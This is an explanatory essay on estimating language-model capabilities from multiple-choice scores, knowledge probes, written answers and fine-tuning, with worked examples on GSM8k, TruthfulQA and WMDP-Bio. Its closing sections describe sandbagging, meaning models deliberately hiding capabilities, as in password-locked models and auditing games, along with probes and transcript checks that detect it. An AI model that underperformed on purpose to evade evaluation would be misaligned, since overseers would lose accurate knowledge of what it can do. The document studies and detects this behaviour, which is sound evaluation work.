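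For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model sampled no correct answer in any wording and had less than a 1% probability of writing the reference answer. A model with a 0.3% chance of answering correctly would fail 1,000 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so its chance on most of these questions is probably lower. The probe's success is unlikely to be luck, because random ranking would produce the 7.2% only if each question had about seven distinct wrong candidates, and 1,000 samples probably contain more.

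### The case against counting it

The answers that never appear in 1,000 samples also support the opposite conclusion, because the probe could rank them first only after the researchers had added them to the list. When the models always took the most probable next token, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Letting the probe choose among the models' own samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the reference answer to those samples raised it to 32.0%. So 8.3 of the 10.8 points gained depend on someone who already has the correct answer adding it to the list.

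On this view, a system has a capability only if it can use the information it contains. When a probe is used on a lettered test, the list of options supplies the right answer, the answer key trains the probe, and the probe makes the choice, so the accuracy belongs to the whole arrangement and not to the model alone. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a similar view, counting a task as within a model's capability if the model's chance of success exceeds a set minimum, and as out of reach if that chance is practically zero. By this definition, the answers behind the 7.2% are out of reach, even if a probe ranks them well.

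Even a linear probe can do part of the task. Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state hold the numbers 23 and 34. A probe that gives each a weight of 1 outputs 57, although the model has not added them. Ashuach and colleagues found that in mathematics, the information a probe decodes may not even be specific to the model.

However, this position can make capability depend on trivial details of the prompt. By this standard, the model that answered yes to every logical argument would have no ability to check arguments, even though adding four solved examples to the prompt raised its accuracy to 81%. Anyone who wants to count that result as capability has to specify which prompts and tools are allowed.

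### A capability under stated conditions

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. These conditions include the prompt and how the evaluator samples replies. Roughly, a model can do what it would reliably do if it tried, where "trying" means only that its output is best explained as directed at the task and doesn't imply intention.

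The explanation matters because a model can be right by coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct reply is no evidence that it can add. Under Harding and Sharadin's test, changing one of the numbers should change the reply, but rewording the question should not. For a lettered test, swapping in a question with a different right answer should change which option the model chooses, but rotating the options should not.

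Under the definition, some errors on TruthfulQA may also not show that a model lacks the capability. If a model repeats a misconception because it is imitating what people commonly write, its reply isn't a failed attempt to state the truth. The evaluator then needs a prompt that gets the model to attempt to state the truth.

Harding and Sharadin set no limit on how hard an evaluator may search for the right conditions. They exclude a prompt that contains the answer, because repetition would then explain the output better than capability would. Any other limit has to come from the evaluator, who might allow five solved examples, 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a threshold fitted on 100 labelled questions. The evaluator can base the limit on how people will use the model. A customer of a chat service can change only the prompt, but someone with the weights can also change the hidden states, so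 the same decoded answer may count in an estimate of what the model can do for someone with the weights but not for the customer.

How the definition treats edits to hidden states is less clear. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns tokens into logits, so moving a threshold on the logits changes only the conditions. Editing the hidden states arguably changes the function itself. The edited model's accuracy would then be indirect evidence about the original model, which is how they treat fine-tuning. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a looser standard. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to gain it.

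### Opposite gaps in the same model

Two benchmarks from Park and colleagues test these positions. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B. Where the model or probe had four options, the correction for guessing is in brackets.

| | GSM8k | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a letter | 47.8% (30.4%) | 58.8% (45.1%) |
| Knowledge probe | 50.3% (33.7%) | 80.1% (73.5%) |
| Writing its own answer | 91.6% | 41.7% |
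| Writing its own answer, hidden states edited | 90.7% | 44.2% |

On GSM8k, the probe scores more than 40 points below what the model can achieve. The probe reads one vector when the model has to name a letter, and by then the model mostly hasn't taken the steps that lead to the answer. It presumably takes them when it writes its own solution.

This is a performance constraint in Firestone's sense, and letting the model write removes it. The result supports the distinction between competence and performance but counts against using a probe to measure competence. It also limits a diagnosis proposed by Villuri and colleagues, who call a verdict absent if neither the logits nor a probe can recover it, as happened when a small model had to judge where a path of four to six steps ended. Their diagnosis covers only what the model can decide immediately. The GSM8k result shows that a model can later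 compute an answer that was barely decodable at the start.

On TruthfulQA, the probe scores far higher than any output the researchers got from Qwen, with or without the edit. After the correction for guessing, the letter score is close to the score for written answers, while the probe scores 73.5%.

Part of that difference comes from the task, since recognising an answer is easier than writing one. The edit may also have been weak. The written answers came from a one-layer version of the edit, which raised Qwen's letter score by only 1.8 points. The same version raised Llama's letter score by 11.1 points, so Llama's written answers would be a better test of whether the edit releases knowledge.

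Qwen's score on TruthfulQA is about 80% if decoded answers count, and 58.8% or 41.7%, depending on the format, if only unaided answers do. The conditional view is the most sensible on both benchmarks. Under it, Qwen gets credit for 91.6% on GSM8k, because asking for a written answer is very little help, but not for the probe's 80.1% on TruthfulQA until the model reaches that score with some stated amount of elicitation.

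### How much help releases an answer

Sometimes a modest amount of help is enough for a model to match the probe's accuracy. When Villuri and colleagues let their 0.6-billion-parameter model reason for up to 2,048 tokens, it judged 90.2% of the arguments correctly, while a probe of its states before any reasoning scored 89.8%. These similar scores don't show that the two were right about the same arguments. The model may also have worked out its verdicts while reasoning instead of expressing ones it already had.

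The labels can matter as much as the amount of help. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to reply "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" otherwise. With one order of the options, the difference between the two logits ranked the arguments almost perfectly backwards in the 4-billion-parameter model (AUC 0.03), and moving the threshold couldn't fix this. With the labels "yes" and "no", the same model was right 93.2% of the time. From the letter version alone, the model would seem unable to judge whether premises support a conclusion, but the failure is in how it matches its judgment to a letter.

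Reasoning also helps models recall facts, even when no calculation is needed. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k at every k up to 100, and in some cases nearly doubled it. They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On one set of factual questions, accuracy on a single attempt was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% with this filler, which contains no facts. Real reasoning helped more, mostly because the model recalled related facts before answering.

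So a model that can reason first may still be able to produce an answer that never appears in many direct attempts. This may not apply to the 7.2% in *Inside-Out*, which came from smaller models without a reasoning mode. Pass@100 is also a generous standard, because one correct answer in 100 tries is enough and the model doesn't have to pick it out.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate stored facts from accessible ones without looking inside the model. A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. The model knows the fact if it can also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For instance, it has to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning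 the leading models couldn't recall 25–33%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not know directly.

The definitions account for some of the gap between encoding and knowledge. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it must pass four tests to count as knowing the fact. If it passed each test independently 90% of the time, it would encode 99% of the facts and know 66%, even if it had no special difficulty recalling them. The gain from reasoning is more convincing because the standard for knowledge is the same with and without reasoning.

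Calderon and colleagues also found that models were worse at answering the reversed questions than the direct ones, but no worse at recognising the answers in a multiple-choice version. They suggest that models may be able to express, in the right context, some of the knowledge that seems accessible only from hidden states. If so, evaluators would have reason to look for a better prompt when a probe outperforms the model's output.

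### Fine-tuning as a test

When no prompt gets the model to give the decoded answers, the evaluator can train it a little. Training creates a different model, but Harding and Sharadin argue that if very little computation is enough to get those answers, the original probably had the ability already. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning (training on graded attempts) can teach reasoning models to retrieve stored facts better.

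Greenblatt (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested how well fine-tuning recovers capabilities that a model is known to have. The models were trained to hide some of their capabilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden performance in full. It could even restore other capabilities, locked behind a different password, that the demonstrations could hardly have taught. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations. The models also had working capabilities before they were locked, and a fact that a model has never been able to state may be harder to elicit.

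For Qwen on TruthfulQA, the evaluator would fine-tune the model on the questions that trained the probe, then compare the fine-tuned model with the probe on new questions. A fine-tuned model can learn the benchmark's cues as easily as a probe can, so the evaluator should also fine-tune a second copy on the answer options alone. Both copies should also write their own answers with no options shown. To see how much a model learns from the fine-tuning itself, the evaluator can repeat the fine-tuning on a model whose probe does poorly.

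Suppose training on 50 examples raised Qwen's letter score to nearly 80%, well above the options-only copy, and improved its written answers by a similar amount. People who count only what a model can output would have good reason to accept that the probe had found a real ability. If only the letter score rose, the training would have improved at most Qwen's ability to recognize the right answer, and perhaps only its use of cues. If neither score rose after good demonstrations, ample reasoning and several prompts, the case for counting the decoded answers would be weak, much as Nim's failure with sign language weakened the case for a hidden capacity for grammar.

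The conditional view is hardest to apply when accuracy climbs steadily from 50 training examples to 5,000, because any limit on "modest" training would then be arbitrary. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by how much computation the fine-tuning needs. The curve of accuracy against training would then be more informative than a yes-or-no verdict.

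## Reporting a capability estimate from several measurements

The same scores may have to support either of two opposite claims, and a single best guess supports neither well. A company that wants to rely on a model for technical questions has to claim that the model is competent, so an overestimate is the more harmful error. An underestimate is more harmful when a developer wants to release a model without extra safeguards and has to claim that it lacks a dangerous capability.

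Developers already consider several versions of a model when they assess dangerous capabilities, although a customer would care only about the version on sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company tested versions from several points in training, including some without safety training. Some versions did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic considered the scores of every version in its assessment, and many of the reported results come from whichever version scored highest.

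In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues found that models tend to score higher on questions that appear online and lower on questions with several writing errors. Leaked questions therefore weaken a claim that a model has a capability, while badly written ones weaken a claim that it lacks one. When the paper's tool flagged a question as leaked, human annotators agreed 86% of the time. But its reported scores imply that it caught only a little over half of the copies the annotators found, so a question it doesn't flag may still have leaked.

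### What each score can bound

Claiming that a model has a capability requires a lower bound on the share of questions it can answer, and claiming that it lacks the capability requires an upper bound. The lower bound is much easier to establish, because a failure may be due to the prompt or the answer format rather than a lack of the capability.

| Measurement | For a claim of competence | For a claim of absence |
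|---|---|---|
| Letter accuracy | Too generous before correcting for guessing and checking for cues | A high score is evidence against the claim, but a low one may be a binding failure |
| Right in every option order | More cautious, though cues in the wording survive reordering | No ceiling |
| Choices-only accuracy | Shows how much of the score the options could explain | No ceiling |
| Open-ended accuracy | A floor on what the model can produce, if the grading is sound | No ceiling, because a better prompt or more reasoning may raise it |
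| Knowledge probe | No floor, because the model may never output the answer | A high score is a warning, and a low one bounds nothing |
| Best score after strong elicitation | A floor for anyone who can give the same help | The nearest thing to a ceiling, but only for the methods tried |

A low probe score bounds nothing because the model may compute the answer later, as Qwen 2.5 7B seems to do on GSM8k.

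### Six scores from one evaluation

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 four-option questions on a factual subject and gets these invented results.

| Measurement | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Letter accuracy, the same in each of two option orders | 62% | 1.5 points |
| Right in both orders | 54% | 1.6 points |
| Choices-only accuracy | 41% | 1.6 points |
| Open-ended accuracy | 45% | 1.6 points |
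| Knowledge probe | 70% | 1.4 points |
| Choices-only probe | 60% | 1.5 points |

The standard errors come from

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n]

With p = 0.62 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.015. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from 59% to 65%. The interval accounts for chance in which questions are on the test, but not for a bad prompt or cues in the options. For the probe figures, we assume that the evaluator divided the questions into ten parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other nine.

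Correcting 62% for guessing gives (0.62 − 0.25)/0.75, or 49%, with a standard error of 2 points. If the model knows 49% of the answers and guesses the rest independently in each order, it should be right in both orders on 0.49 + 0.51/16, or about 52%, of the questions. The observed 54% is close to that, so ordinary guessing can explain most of the inconsistency. A model that always chose the same letter when it didn't know the answer would be right in both orders on only about 49%, provided that the right option had a different letter in each order. None of the six scores measures binding directly, so the evaluator should also run Colors with the same labels. A poor result there would mean that 49% is too low.

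The choices-only score is 21 points below the letter score. Adding the question therefore changed the answer from wrong to right on at least 21% of the items, with a standard error of about 2 points. The true share could be as high as 59%, depending on how much the correct answers in the two tests overlap. The other 41 points of the letter score aren't necessarily due to shortcuts.

The open-ended score of 45% is within sampling error of the guess-corrected 49%, which suggests that lucky guesses account for most of the drop from 62%. But the model could get these scores while answering as few as 7% of the questions correctly in both formats, so the evaluator has to compare the answers item by item. Comparing the formats also assumes that every question makes sense without its options.

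The probe beats the letter score by 8 points. If exactly one of the two is right on 30% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, so the gain is unlikely to be noise. But it is suspiciously large, because the probe never gained more than 3.4 points on the five knowledge tests that Park and colleagues used. The evaluator should compare the probe with a recalibrated output before treating the gain as evidence of hidden knowledge.

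The choices-only probe is a bigger concern because it scores 60% without the questions, almost as high as the model's score with them. Chandak and colleagues point out that any one classifier gives only a lower bound on how well the options can be told apart, so a better one might score higher. At this point, it makes more sense to spend money on better questions than on a better probe.

A report could defend the following summary:

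> The model wrote correct answers to 45% of the questions without seeing the options (95% interval 42% to 48%). When given the options, it chose the right one 62% of the time, which is consistent with knowing about half of the answers and guessing the rest, although cues in the options may have helped. A probe found the right option for 70% of the questions, but a probe without access to the questions reached 60%, so the 70% does not establish that the model knows more of the answers.

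Suppose the evaluator had set a threshold of 50% before the test. The evaluation does not support a claim that the model can answer at least half of the questions unaided, because the whole interval for open-ended answers is below 50%. It also does not support a claim that the model could not reach 50% even with help, because the evaluator hasn't tried longer reasoning, more solved examples or fine-tuning, and the probe result is a reason to try them.

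### A test of hazardous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice tests for knowledge related to dangerous weapons. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option questions about facts that are harmless in themselves, though knowing them may indicate more dangerous knowledge. A high score doesn't show that a model could help someone cause harm.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed texts related to the subject of WMDP-Bio. They used WMDP-Bio to support the claim that the filtered models lacked knowledge of that subject.

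The original test was a poor measure of this, because always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The researchers gave three larger models the options without the questions, and the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, and the researchers classed these as open to shortcuts and removed them. If the models' successes had been independent, they would have shared only about 180 correct answers, so they probably relied on many of the same cues or facts. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the reported training data of one of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, ended before WMDP's release.

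To make a cloze version, the researchers used another model to find the 197 questions that make no sense without their options, then removed them, leaving 1,076. The table includes two filtered models and, for comparison, two models from other developers.

| Model | All 1,273 | The 405 removed | The 868 kept | Cloze, 1,076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
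| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

The choice of test version changes the conclusion. On the full test, the filtered models score about 15 points above chance and, after the correction for guessing, seem to keep more than half of the unfiltered model's knowledge. On the cloze version, they score at chance. The choice also affects comparisons between models. Gemma 3 4B is 8 points ahead of the unfiltered model on the full test but level with it on the cloze version.

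On the 868 questions that remained, the filtered models score about 9 points above chance, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Some of this may come from cues that the three larger models missed, since Ovcharov found that filtering questions this way leaves cues that other models can use. It may also come from general knowledge of biology, or from knowledge that the models retained despite their own filtering. The case that the knowledge is absent therefore depends heavily on the cloze scores.

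A chance-level cloze score alone would be weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, because cloze scoring often understates what models know on exam questions. Even Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 26 points lower on the cloze version than on the full test. The result is more informative here because the unfiltered model, with the same architecture and amount of training, scores 36.3% on the cloze version. This shows that the cloze version can detect the knowledge in a model of this kind.

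The 405 removed questions also provide some evidence about knowledge. Filtering biology texts out of the training data lowered accuracy on these questions by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 points on the remaining questions. The filtering should have made little difference if models solved the removed questions only from their form, so some of the "shortcuts" probably involved recognising a true statement about biology. An evaluator can sensibly leave these questions out when claiming that a model has a capability, but should report both groups when claiming that it lacks one.

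### Testing whether the knowledge was absent or hidden

Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format can't explain why the filtered models scored lower. To test whether the filter had lowered scores by removing practice with such questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points.

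The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of unwanted text. Circuit breaking produced slightly lower multiple-choice scores than filtering, but its effect quickly disappeared when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to the test. The filtered models' scores did not rise after the same fine-tuning. An evaluator who saw only the original letter scores would have judged the circuit-breaking model at least as ignorant as the filtered ones, although it still had the knowledge.

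The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text better than the alternatives did. This is much stronger evidence that a capability is absent than a low score is. However, the researchers note that different attacks might have worked better, so their results give only a lower bound on what an attacker could get out of a model.

In another experiment, the researchers altered the models' internal vectors with an edit they had optimised on 32 separate questions. The edit was surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores but failed on the cloze version. They suspect that it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Any edit that raises only letter accuracy may be doing the same.

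The claim that knowledge is absent applies only to what the models have stored. The filtered models did well on a separate set of biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A report on such a model should therefore specify whether the user can give it documents or a search tool.

### Internal readouts in practice

An internal readout requires access to the model's hidden states, which usually means having the weights, so outside evaluators can't run one on a closed model unless the developer cooperates. The studies that decoded the correct option, or traced how a model names it, used open models with up to 72 billion parameters and DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Boppana and colleagues probed much larger models, but only for the model's own final answer, so their probes aren't designed to find knowledge that the model fails to use.

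For models that reason at length, the evaluator also has to decide which token to read the answer from. When a model answers directly, the obvious choice is the final token of the prompt, but a long reply has thousands of tokens to choose from. Boppana and colleagues' probes can make a prediction at any point in the reply. In 215 of 522 replies by DeepSeek-R1 to MMLU questions, the probe's confidence in its prediction stayed at or above 90% throughout, so the choice of token hardly matters for those replies.

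For some questions, the result depends heavily on when the probe is read. On one question about the output of a line of Python code, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, with confidence rising to 90%. At step 38, the model's written reasoning changed to account for the question being about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed with it. Readings before and after that step would therefore have given different answers. An evaluator should fix the position, the layer and the type of probe before seeing the test results, because choosing the best of many readings will inflate the score.

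No developer or government evaluator appears to have published a knowledge probe's accuracy alongside a released model's multiple-choice score in 2025 or 2026. The closest examples use internal methods for other purposes. Anthropic included a biology knowledge test in a set of experiments that suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated, which changes the test conditions but doesn't decode an answer from the hidden states. Anthropic also checked for deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, partly by having another Claude model grade 1,000 written transcripts for signs such as refusal and deliberate inaccuracy. The blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of this check in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

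The UK AI Security Institute has tested internal probes for sandbagging, though on models built for the experiment (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). The probes did better than reading transcripts but also raised false alarms. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models as well, so a rise in the score doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. This ambiguity matters less when the claim is that a model lacks a capability, because the higher score is the one to report either way.
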